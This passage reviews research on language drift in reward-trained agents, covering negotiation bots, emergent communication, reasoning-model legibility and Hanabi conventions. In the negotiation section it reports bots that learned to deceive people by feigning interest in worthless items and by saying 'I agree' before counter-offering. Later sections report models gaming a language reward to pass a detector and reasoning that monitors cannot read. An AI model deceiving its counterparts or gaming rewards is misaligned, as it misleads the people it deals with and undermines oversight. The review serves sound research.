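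| Bot | Score with imitation bot | Deals with imitation bot | Score with people | Deals with people | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 / 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% | 5.47 |
| Reinforcement | 7.1 / 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% | 5.86 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 / 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% | not reported |
| Reinforcement and rollouts | 8.3 / 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% | not reported |

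The bot with both additions looks far stronger than plain imitation until it meets people. Its overall score is the share of dialogues that end in a deal multiplied by its average score in those deals:

- Both additions, with the imitation bot: 0.944 × 8.8 = 8.3
- Both additions, with people: 0.572 × 8.0 = 4.6
- Imitation only, with people: 0.765 × 6.2 = 4.7

When this bot reached a deal with a person, it earned 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation bot. But it failed to reach a deal in more than two out of five dialogues. It beat the imitation bot by 2.9 points in the simulated test, but overall it scored 0.1 points lower with people, a difference too small to rank the two.

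Facebook announced that its best bot had matched human negotiators. The bot slightly outscored the people it faced, by 4.6 to 4.2, but its stubbornness lowered both scores. The two sides together earned 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 when people faced the imitation bot. Pairs of people in the original data averaged 6.0 points each. The rollout bot, which combined imitation of human dialogue with planning and was not trained for reward, had the highest overall score of any bot with people, at 5.2.

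The *perplexity* column shows how well each bot predicts what people write, with lower figures being better. A perplexity of 5 means roughly that the bot is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Reinforcement learning raised the figure by about 7 per cent, even with the supervised updates. Because rollouts choose whole messages, Lewis and colleagues also had each bot rank 2,083 human messages and recorded the position of the one a person had sent. The average position was about 520 for the two bots without rollouts, 844 for the bot with rollouts alone and 860 for the bot with both reinforcement learning and rollouts. The researchers point out that a worse rank does not necessarily mean worse English, because a bot may choose a different message that is also good English. Neither measure could show how often people would walk away from a negotiation.

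### Fluent English, unsuitable tactics

The bot with both additions averaged 7.2 turns with people, compared with 5.3 for the imitation bot. It often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. In one real dialogue from Lewis's slides, the bot sends "I will take the balls and hat" four times, while the person asks whether it is reading the messages and finally ends the talks. Each of the bot's messages would look ordinary in the human data. The bot's behavior is odd because it ignores the replies, so a method that corrects it one word at a time would change little.

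The tactic worked in training because the imitation bot tended to accept eventually. It had learned from dialogues of which four-fifths ended in agreement, and it could not get angry. Lewis and colleagues observe that people often preferred getting no points to giving in. If the test paid on terms like those of the data collection, refusing out of anger may have cost them little. But responders in the ultimatum game also give up money to punish a stingy proposer. Rollouts repeat the training error during play because the bot predicts a person's reply with a network that underestimates how readily people refuse.

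Another habit came from the wording of the human data. The bot would open with "I agree" or "Deal" without accepting the offer, then make a counter-offer, which its human partners found frustrating. People in the recorded dialogues usually wrote "I agree" near the end, and their partners seldom replied with further bargaining. The researchers think the bot exploited this pattern because, in its simulations, an offer that followed those words was likely to succeed.

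The bots also feigned interest in worthless items. In one game with a person, two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, the bot asked for only the hats. The person accepted, perhaps taking this for a real concession, and the bot scored the full 10 points while the person scored 6. Lewis and colleagues say such bots learned to deceive without anyone programming them to. The researchers expected most messages in the human data to be honest, so a bot that only imitated people would seldom bluff, whereas trying to score points could favour bluffing. The dialogue does not show whether the bot represented the person's beliefs. A bot could learn to ask for a lot and then give up the worthless part simply because that sequence tends to score well.

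Feigned interest is a familiar human tactic, and in this game it worked on a person. Drift in tactics therefore does not always make an agent worse at dealing with people, though it may make the agent less trustworthy. Repeating a demand failed against people because it exploited a weakness that only the simulated partner had.

Freezing the partner was still a reasonable choice, because letting both bots learn could produce bad negotiators even when their words stayed readable. Lewis's slides show two bots arguing over hats in good English, with neither ever dropping its demand. LaFrance's source at Facebook also mentioned other versions of the model that kept to readable English but developed bad strategies.

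### Practising with a less agreeable partner

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of this failure to the agreeable partner. In one example, a simulated partner accepts a deal that gives it two books it does not value, and so scores zero. A bot trained with such a partner has no incentive to learn to compromise.

They tried two remedies on the same game, using the same human data and the same kind of network. One changed the reward, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. If player i scores xᵢ and the partner scores xⱼ, the reward is

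Uᵢ = xᵢ − a · max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) − b · max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ)

A "selfish" bot has a = b = 0, so only its own points count. A "fair" bot has a = b = 0.75 and loses reward when either side gets ahead. If the bot scores 8 and its partner 4, the selfish reward is 8 and the fair reward is 8 − 0.75 × 4 = 5. If each side scores 6, both kinds of bot get a reward of 6, so the fair bot does better with the even split.

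The other remedy changed the practice partner. Chawla and colleagues first trained a selfish bot and a fair bot with the usual imitation partner. They then trained four more bots against frozen copies of these two, which gave six combinations of reward and partner. Any practice dialogue that reached 20 utterances ended with zero points for both sides. A stubborn partner could therefore make the learner lose the whole deal, much as an angry person would. About 100 people then bargained with each of the six bots.

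| Bot's reward | Practice partner | Bot's points | Person's points | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

Among the selfish bots, practising with a selfish partner halved the rate of failed talks compared with the standard recipe in the first row, though the bot took slightly less from each deal (6.54 points instead of 6.96). The six bots' own scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the study does not show that the new training raised a bot's score. The benefit was clearer for people, who earned about 1.5 points more with the selfish bot that had practised with a selfish partner than with the standard one. Bots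 with the fair reward rarely failed to reach a deal, whichever partner they had practised with, and people liked them better and were more satisfied with the outcome.

Mismatched records, rather than anger, probably account for some of the failed negotiations in 2017. Lewis and colleagues counted a dialogue as a failure whenever the two sides recorded different deals. In the later study, the records differed in nearly 30 per cent of cases, mostly because the bot or the person made a mistake, and Chawla and colleagues corrected them by hand. Their standard selfish bot, which is equivalent to the reinforcement bot of Lewis and colleagues, failed to reach a deal with people in 19.8 per cent of dialogues, compared with 32.7 per cent in 2017. The two studies also recruited people from different platforms, so these rates are not directly comparable. The 2017 failure rate rose from 23.5 per cent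 with the imitation bot to 42.8 per cent with the most aggressive one, which suggests that tactics also contributed.

Two standard selfish bots deadlock, each repeating its demands until the dialogue runs out of turns, so the selfish practice partner was not a more accurate copy of a person. But practicing with a partner that could refuse taught the learner that refusal was possible, which practicing with the agreeable imitation had failed to do. The learner got its English from the human dialogues and some of the missing skill at compromise from practice, without any new human data. The fair reward came from an economic theory of what people care about.

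Chawla and colleagues suggest that a bot might do best after practising with many kinds of partner, since it could learn when to push for more and when to concede. They tried to train one, but training became unstable when the partner was no longer fixed. They suspect that the dialogues in this game are too short for a bot to work out what sort of partner it has.

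## Why language drifts under reward and how it is held in place

Many cooperative language tasks have the same gap in their reward as the Facebook bots did. A speaker sends a message, a listener acts on it, and the reward depends only on whether the action was right, not on whether a person would have understood the message. Any code the pair shares can therefore replace English. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers studied this problem with small networks and simple games. The problem has since returned in large language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing.

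### Why reward does not protect English

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse a very small case. (Lewis is the Mike Lewis of the Facebook project.) An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Both earn 1 point if the button is red for a triangle or blue for a square. Let p be the probability that the instructor sends the message that is right in English, and q the probability that the executor does what the message means in English. Their expected reward is

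pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The first term covers the cases in which both agents use English, and the second those in which both use it backwards. The total reaches its maximum of 1 when p and q are both 1, and also when both are 0, in which case "push red" means "push blue". Jacob and colleagues prove that the agents end up with the backwards code whenever p + q starts below 1. For example, if the executor follows English 70 per cent of the time and the instructor only 20 per cent, the executor gains by doing the opposite of what it reads, and it unlearns English faster than the instructor learns it.

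Reward does not push agents that start with meaningless symbols towards a human-like language either. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a guessing game with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One bot saw the object, and the other knew which two attributes to find out, such as colour and shape. They exchanged single symbols over two rounds. The bots practised on 80 per cent of the objects and learned to name the requested attributes of these perfectly in every version of the game. Their scores on the remaining objects depended on how many symbols they had.

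| Symbols for asker and answerer | Code the bots settled on | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | A pair of symbols for each whole object, mostly ignoring the question | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 | Symbols whose meaning depends on the question and the round | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4, answerer has no memory | One symbol for each attribute, and one for each value of it | 74.4% |

The last code builds descriptions from reusable parts, as human languages do. It would have earned full reward in the other versions too, but the bots adopted it only after the researchers removed the memory and spare symbols that made other codes possible. Even then, a person would have needed a glossary to know that "Y" was a question about shape.

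### Grammar, meaning and use

Agents that start with English can lose it in several ways. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studied a speaker that describes one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener can pick it out. Most of the speakers in the paper learned English from human captions and the game from reward.

*Structural drift* is a loss of grammar and fluency, as when one speaker produced "it is camping camping". The researchers measured it by the probability that a language model trained on ordinary text assigns to the message. In *semantic drift*, words change their meaning, though the sentence may be grammatical. One speaker used "tree" for the ground. The researchers measured this drift by the message's probability given the picture and by its overlap with human captions. *Pragmatic drift* is a difference between what the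 trained listener and a person take a message to mean. It is the hardest kind to measure because the measurement requires human listeners. The researchers estimated it by subtracting the human success rate from the trained listener's.

The table gives success rates on the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Speaker | With the listener it trained with | With people |
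|---|---|---|
| Reward only, starting from meaningless symbols | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen caption model, with reward used to choose among its sentences | 83% | 86% |

Pragmatic drift can occur even when every message is good English and true. In a further experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right picture. When reward changed only this choice, people chose the right picture 92 per cent of the time and the trained listener 88 per cent. When reward also changed how both agents processed the pictures, the listener rose to 96 per cent and people fell to 88. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. The two agents had given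 the sentence some extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. A test of grammar or truth would not have detected this, or the Facebook bots' habit of saying "I agree" before making a counter-offer.

### The translation game

To measure drift closely, researchers need a task in which they know what the English should have been. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one agent translate French picture captions into English and a second translate that English into German. Both agents had already learned translation from transcripts of talks. During the game, the first agent's reward depended on the probability the second assigned to the correct German caption, while the second learned to translate whatever English it received. The researchers scored both steps with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely word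 sequences match a human translation.

| Training in the game | French to English | French to German via English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German-writing agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn from the task alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with reward for probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with reward for probable English that fits the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

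With no constraint except a limit on message length, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. One message ended "watching on the table table table table", and the second agent still produced a good German sentence about a man looking at a table. In another run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child". The word appeared in 15 of the 35 test messages that should have contained "child", though nothing in the training data linked the two. Messages were limited to the length of the French sentence because the first agent otherwise tended to repeat the same word.

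### Fixing or sharing the partner

Freezing one agent, as Facebook did, can limit performance. In the translation game, freezing the agent that wrote English kept the English intact, but the German score stopped at 22.37. Lazaridou and colleagues instead froze a listener that had learned from human captions. This raised the success rate with people from 69 to 75 per cent for their speaker with a KL penalty, but lowered it from 71 to 68 per cent for a speaker that learned from captions and reward at once. The learner can also exploit a frozen partner's weaknesses, as the Facebook bots did when they kept repeating a demand.

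Jacob and colleagues had one executor work with several instructors on different tasks. In the button game, they added a second instructor for whom the right colours were reversed. The instructors start with the same habits, so at first their effects on the executor cancel out. Meanwhile, each instructor learns to send the messages that the executor already understands. They prove that, in this setup, an executor that starts out following English more than half the time keeps following it.

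They tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and an executor controls the army. The agents first imitated 5,392 games played by pairs of people. The instructor could choose only from 500 common human instructions, so the grammar could not change, but the meanings could. After reinforcement learning on the original rules, an executor sometimes trained spearmen when told to train swordmen, which helped win games because spearmen were slightly stronger. The executor's rates of building the wrong unit, summed across all unit types, came to 2.98 after ordinary training and 1.98 after training on three versions of the rules.

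The win rates are weaker evidence. The ordinary executor won 48.4 per cent of games when paired with an instructor that imitated people, and the multitask executor won 60.7 per cent. But the multitask executor had played three times as many games in total. With as much practice, the ordinary executor won 59.2 per cent, so much of the gap came from experience. The extra practice raised the ordinary executor's win rate by 21 points with its own instructor, but by only 11 with the human-like one.

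### Staying close to human text

A designer can also constrain the language directly. With a KL penalty, the agent maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here the anchor policy τ is the language model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the anchor gives "child" a probability of 0.5 at some point in a sentence and "punk" a probability of 0.0001. A policy that always writes "child" at that point has a divergence of 0.7 from the anchor, while one that always writes "punk" has a divergence of 9.2. The agent will write "punk" if the extra reward exceeds β times the difference between these divergences.

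In the picture game, the KL penalty repaired most of the grammar and raised success with people from 62 to 69 per cent. But a speaker trained only to imitate captions, with no reward, reached 78 per cent, so the penalty limited the damage from reward training without making that training useful to people. The penalty also does not discourage the speaker from giving a private meaning to a sentence that the anchor would probably have written anyway, such as "Mike has a hat".

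Lee and colleagues rewarded the agent for English to which a language model assigned high probability. This restored much of the grammar, but the reward did not depend on the meaning of the French sentence. In their invented example of the danger, an agent uses "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In practice, their agent overused quotation marks, which were common in the language model's training text but rare in captions.

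Another remedy is to mix in supervised updates on human examples, as Facebook did. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, measured the tradeoff in the translation game. With a small weight on the human examples, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted. A large weight protected the English but reduced the German gain to about 9 points.

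Their alternative, *seeded iterated learning*, uses human text only to train the first model. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the current model, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher on the task for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many examples.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages, and start again.

The idea is that a short period of imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than oddities. After most rounds, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's. The method raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. When the researchers switched it off partway through training, the German score kept improving but the English score fell sharply, because the reward was still pushing the agents away from English. The agents also continued to garble rare words. In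 a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report that supervised updates can collapse late in training and that iterated learning makes a model worse at predicting human text. They combine the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Tying words to pictures

A message can be probable English and still be false, so Lee and colleagues added a reward for messages that matched the picture behind the caption, as judged by a separate model trained on pictures with human captions. Adding this reward raised the English score from 21.63 to 23.65, and they found no more cases like "punk" for "child". Without the reward for probable English, the picture reward brought the English score only to 14.20, because a string of relevant words can match a picture without being a sentence.

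This remedy needs a picture or other record of what each message is about, which is easy to supply for a caption but much harder for a promise or a threat. The remedy also checks only whether the message fits the scene, so "Mike has a hat" would pass.

### Separating the move from its wording

A negotiating bot has to decide what to offer and how to phrase it. If reward changes only the first decision, it cannot damage the phrasing. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot with three parts. A parser turns a message such as "I am willing to pay $15" into a simple code, propose(price=15). A manager, the only part that reinforcement learning changes, chooses the code for the reply. A generator then finds a suitable sentence in human dialogues and fills in the new price.

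The researchers collected 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over goods advertised on Craigslist, and then had people bargain with the bots. On a scale from 1 to 5 for reasonable human behaviour, human partners scored 4.3. A selfish bot trained word by word scored 1.7, and three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of everything it wrote. A selfish bot with the three-part design scored 2.8, but it reached a deal in only 22 per cent of its talks, compared with 91 per cent for pairs of people. The three-part design had protected its wording, but like the Facebook bots, it had still learned to insist on its offer because its simulated partner usually gave in. A bot that imitated people's moves and followed a hand-written rule to split the difference on price reached a deal 75 per cent of the time and scored 3.6.

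Hand-written codes work only where a designer can list the possible moves. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) let the model learn its own codes from human dialogues, using ten variables with twenty values each. One network chooses a code and another turns it into words, and reward changes only the first. On Facebook's game, this bot scored 7.27 points with a simulated partner, and a bot trained word by word scored 7.61. Across all the test games, the word-by-word bot used just 5 different replies, while the bot with learned codes used 202. On a set of customer-service dialogues, both bots completed about 79 per cent of the tasks, but perplexity was 5.22 for the bot with learned codes and 17.11 for the word-by-word bot.

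Learned codes do not remove drift entirely. On the customer-service task, reward training lowered the overlap with human replies from 19.1 to 12.8 BLEU, even though the network that wrote the words had not changed. Codes made of continuous numbers were unstable, probably because reward training produced codes that the writing network had not been trained on. The tests used no human partners, so they do not show whether the bots' varied tactics would have worked on people. Meta's CICERO later separated planning from wording in a similar way to play Diplomacy.

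### Written reasoning in language models

Large language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers reward them for correct answers during training. The training involves no second agent, but the reasoning works somewhat like a message from the model to itself. The reasoning has to help the model reach the answer, whether or not a person can follow it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason this way without first imitating worked examples. It earned reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the two main languages of its original training text.

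The training did include a KL penalty, but β was only 0.001. At that weight, the penalty for the "punk" in the earlier example would be less than 0.01. DeepSeek also replaced the anchor with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the language could change, but not how far it could move from the original model.

DeepSeek first trained its next model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a *language-consistency reward*, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If 90 out of 100 words are in English and English is the target, the reward is 0.9. In a comparison of training with and without this reward, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly with it. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the drop because people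 preferred the more readable text.

How much performance a model loses when it is trained to keep to one language may depend on the model and the design of the reward. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model in which reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and a consistency reward restored it with no loss of accuracy. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplies the reward by a term for the language and script of the reasoning, so a correct answer receives a lower reward if the model reasoned in the wrong language. The larger of its two models learned to reason in Cantonese, and its benchmark average came within 1.20 points of an earlier version that could not.

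Models can also game a reward for using a particular language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines models that received one reward for using the target language and another from a stronger model that judged their reasoning. The models often reasoned partly in Chinese and English and added just enough of the target language to pass an automatic detector.

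Even reasoning written entirely in English may be impossible to follow, and researchers disagree on how to measure this. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several definitions of legibility. Some researchers ask people whether they can interpret the text, some use an AI judge instead, and others test whether a weaker model can use it to catch bad answers. According to the paper, reasoning can look coherent at each step and still leave out a crucial part that only a strong model could fill in. A score for grammar or language would not reveal this gap.

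Drift is visible in current models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that people online call the peculiar style of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish" and share tools for translating it into plain English. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check that an answer is correct.) The paper proves that any limit on how far a model's language may drift also limits the highest expected reward it can reach. The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which real training may never find, so a constraint can still raise the score in practice. In the translation game, rewarding good English raised the German score from 24.51 to 27.87, probably because it gave the agents fewer useless codes to explore.

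The same paper finds that each training run drifts in its own way, much as separate runs of the lever game settle on different levers. A model used to check another model's reasoning may therefore be unable to read it, even if both were trained on the same tasks.

Agents can also drift apart in what they mean by the same terms. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on events they can all observe and approving only the terms they apply in nearly the same way. The agents then use only approved terms when they reason about something important, and repeat the tests later to catch changes in meaning. This reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 per cent in simulations and by 51 per cent with fine-tuned language models. But agents that all use "punk" for "child" would pass these tests, so the tests protect human meanings only if people, or models that reliably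 use words as people do, take part.

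## How self-play agents fail with people in Hanabi and Overcooked

Agents can drift from human conventions even when they don't communicate in natural language. Hanabi allows only a few fixed kinds of hint, and the research version of Overcooked allows no messages. In both games, self-play agents have settled on conventions that people do not share, such as what a hint implies or which way to walk around a counter.

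### How a Hanabi hint gains extra meaning

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. It scores a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own.

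On each turn, a player takes one of these actions:

- **Hint:** name a colour or a rank and point out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard:** throw away a card and regain a token.
- **Play:** put down a card from one's own hand. If it is not the next card for its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. A team that loses all three scores zero.

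Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and rank of every card they need to play. Good players therefore use each hint to convey more than its literal content.

In an example from Bard and colleagues, with names added here, Ann takes her turn before Ben and Cara. No red card is on the table yet. Ben holds a red 1, which he could play, and a yellow 1, which is useless because another yellow 1 has already been played. Ann points to the first card and tells him it is red, but not what number it is. Suppose the only red card Ben can see is a 2 in Cara's hand. Only three of the nine red cards he can't see are 1s, so based on the literal hint alone, playing the card would fail two times in three. Ben plays it anyway, because Ann had little reason to mention it unless he could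 use it. Bard and colleagues note that even beginners reason like this in their first game.

Experienced players also use a move called the *finesse*. Suppose the white stack needs a 2, and Ann tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. The card is the red 2, but Cara is likely to take it for the white one and play it, which would lose the team a life. Ben can see Cara's card and realizes that Ann's hint would make sense if he held the red 1 in a predictable position, such as that of his newest card. He plays that card, and Cara's red 2 then fits on top. Ann's hint gets both cards played, although it was only about Cara's.

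Some conventions are more efficient than human ones but much less natural for people. The program HatBot gives a number to each action it might recommend to a teammate. It adds up the numbers of the actions it recommends to all its teammates, divides by a fixed number, and uses its choice of hint to signal the remainder. Each teammate can see the others' hands, so it can work out their numbers and subtract them to find its own instruction. One hint can therefore direct the whole team. A related program, WTFWThat, got a perfect score in 87.2 per cent of its four-player games, compared with 26.5 per cent for FireFlower, which uses human-style conventions. Training an agent only to score highly does nothing to favour the human style.

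### Near-perfect with a copy, close to zero with a stranger

Agents that have agreed on a policy can play Hanabi almost perfectly. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduced SPARTA, which adds search to an already trained policy. Before a move, SPARTA simulates how the game might continue and looks for a better action than the policy's usual choice. It averaged 24.61 points out of 25, up from a previous best of 24.08. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that SPARTA got a perfect score in 75 per cent of games. Some shuffles make 25 points impossible, so there is little room left to improve. But SPARTA infers the hidden cards by assuming that its partner follows the agreed policy.

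Bard and colleagues tested how agents play together without any prior agreement. They used ten agents from independent runs of one learning method, ACHA, and one agent trained with a different method, Rainbow. Each pair played 1,000 games. The agents scored 20 points or more with copies of themselves but far less with one another, and some scored essentially zero with every unfamiliar partner. Four-player teams made up of one agent and three copies of another showed the same pattern.

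The agents had learned different meanings for the same hints. In one ACHA agent's games, a hint of any colour suggested that the partner could discard its fourth card, and the partner did so about 40 per cent of the time. Another agent used different colours to indicate which card to play. If the second agent tells the first that a card is blue to get it played, the first may discard its fourth card instead.

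Independent Rainbow runs, by contrast, learned nearly identical strategies. They mostly gave rank hints, typically to show that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that Rainbow had few strategies to choose from because it remembers only the last action. This similarity did not help Rainbow agents play with ACHA agents.

Hand-written programs can be just as inflexible. A rule-based program called SmartBot crashed when paired with ACHA agents because they made moves that its rules treated as impossible. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams still scored zero.

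Hanabi's scoring rule makes these failures look more extreme. A team that builds 15 points and then loses its last life gets zero, the same as a team that never plays a card correctly. Some researchers instead count the cards played before the failure, and Bard and colleagues found that this choice greatly affects scores with unfamiliar partners.

### Measuring what players read into hints

Cross-play scores show that conventions clash, but not which conventions are involved. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) look for conventions in individual plays. For each card played, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The *convention gap* is the average predicted probability of failure minus the actual failure rate. Suppose five plays have an average predicted risk of 40 per cent. If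 only one fails, the actual rate is 20 per cent and the gap is 20 percentage points.

Over many games, the gap is provably zero if a partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. The proof assumes a fair shuffle and a player who uses only what has happened in the game. A nonzero gap therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but not how much. It also does not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who tends to point out playable cards would produce a positive gap without one.

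Fukushima and Puphal used this measure to compare people with agents at five levels of *off-belief learning*, which trains the first level to interpret past actions only literally and lets each higher level infer more from them. The human data were 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games on the website hanab.live. The gaps in the table were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
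|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 agents | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 agents | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 agents | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 agents | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 agents | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

Judged by literal information alone, the higher-level agents took much bigger risks than level 1, yet they failed less often. Three quarters of level 5's gap between expected and actual failure rates comes from the habit of playing a card immediately after the partner names its colour. A colour hint leaves the rank open, so these plays should fail 41.1 per cent of the time, but they failed only 0.8 per cent of the time, a gap of 40.3 points. People have the same habit and nearly the same gap on such plays, at 40.9 points.

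The habit hurts the team when a partner does not share it. When level 5 played a card straight after a colour hint from level 1, the play failed 13.3 per cent of the time. Together they averaged 19.33 points, fewer than the 21.09 averaged by two copies of level 1, the literal player, even though level 5 is much stronger.

Fukushima and Puphal also tried removing conventions from level 5. When they stopped both players from responding at once to a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the players made many of the blocked plays a turn later. Blocking eight of the most important situations one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. Conventions can partly replace one another, so removing a single private habit may not remove the meaning behind it.

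### Hints about a card they do not touch

People and level 5 differ most in *indirect reference*, where a hint about one card prompts the play of another, as in the finesse. On 193 occasions, a person played a card that no hint had ever touched, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. From the literal information alone, 69.6 per cent of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7 per cent did.

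Across all plays that followed a colour hint to another card, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. After rank hints, the gaps were 41.1 and 10.3. Level 5 made such plays about once in 200, and people once in 25. These plays are rare even among people, but they account for about 2 of the 4.5 points that separate people from level 5 overall. The rest is the net result of differences in other situations, such as when people wait before playing a hinted card. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be unable to produce indirect reference, because it treats each hint as if a fixed earlier policy had given it.

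People on hanab.live learn the finesse from their community's published system, the H-Group conventions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes these conventions as a collection of techniques that players mix according to their strength. Pairs with almost no recorded history together still had a gap of 22.1 points, which suggests that they already shared habits. Casual players, who have not learned the system, might have a much smaller gap.

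The Level 5 agent averaged 24.16 points in Hanabi, compared with 18.52 in the human games. Part of that difference comes from human games that ended in zero after three failed plays. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games from the same community with no such failures, in which people averaged 23.37 points. Fukushima and Puphal found the same human use of indirect reference in those games. An agent can therefore outscore these players and still lack the habit of indirect reference that they expect from a partner.

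Fukushima and colleagues also examined about 2,000 games in which people played with one of three rule-based programs. Two of the programs chose hints to prompt particular actions. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without taking into account how the person might act on them. People took similar risks with all three, judging by the literal information they had, but their plays failed 14.4 and 17.6 per cent of the time with the first two programs and 34.4 per cent of the time with Outer, even though Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand. People apparently took Outer's hints as invitations to play, since cards played right after one failed 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for the other programs. These programs did not learn by self-play, but the results show that an agent can mislead people with hints that are true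 and informative.

### Overcooked and its five kitchens

Hanabi players have to guess what they hold, but Carroll and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a simplified version of Overcooked, where both players can see everything. Two cooks move around a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and take it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still or use the object in front of it. The cooks cannot talk, so each has to judge what the other will do next from its movements.

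| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a small space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work when each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | Choosing a direction around a narrow loop |
| Forced Coordination | Passing ingredients and dishes, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Noticing that it is faster to pass onions over a counter than to carry them around it |

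The researchers recorded pairs of Mechanical Turk workers and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split these games into two sets and trained a behavioural clone on each. One clone was available for training other agents, and the other was the human proxy in tests.

The Overcooked study compared a self-play agent with three others. The first was a population agent, trained in a group of three that practised with one another, with an altered copy of the best agent replacing the worst at intervals. The second was the first clone itself. The third was trained as a best response to a human model, with that clone as its partner.

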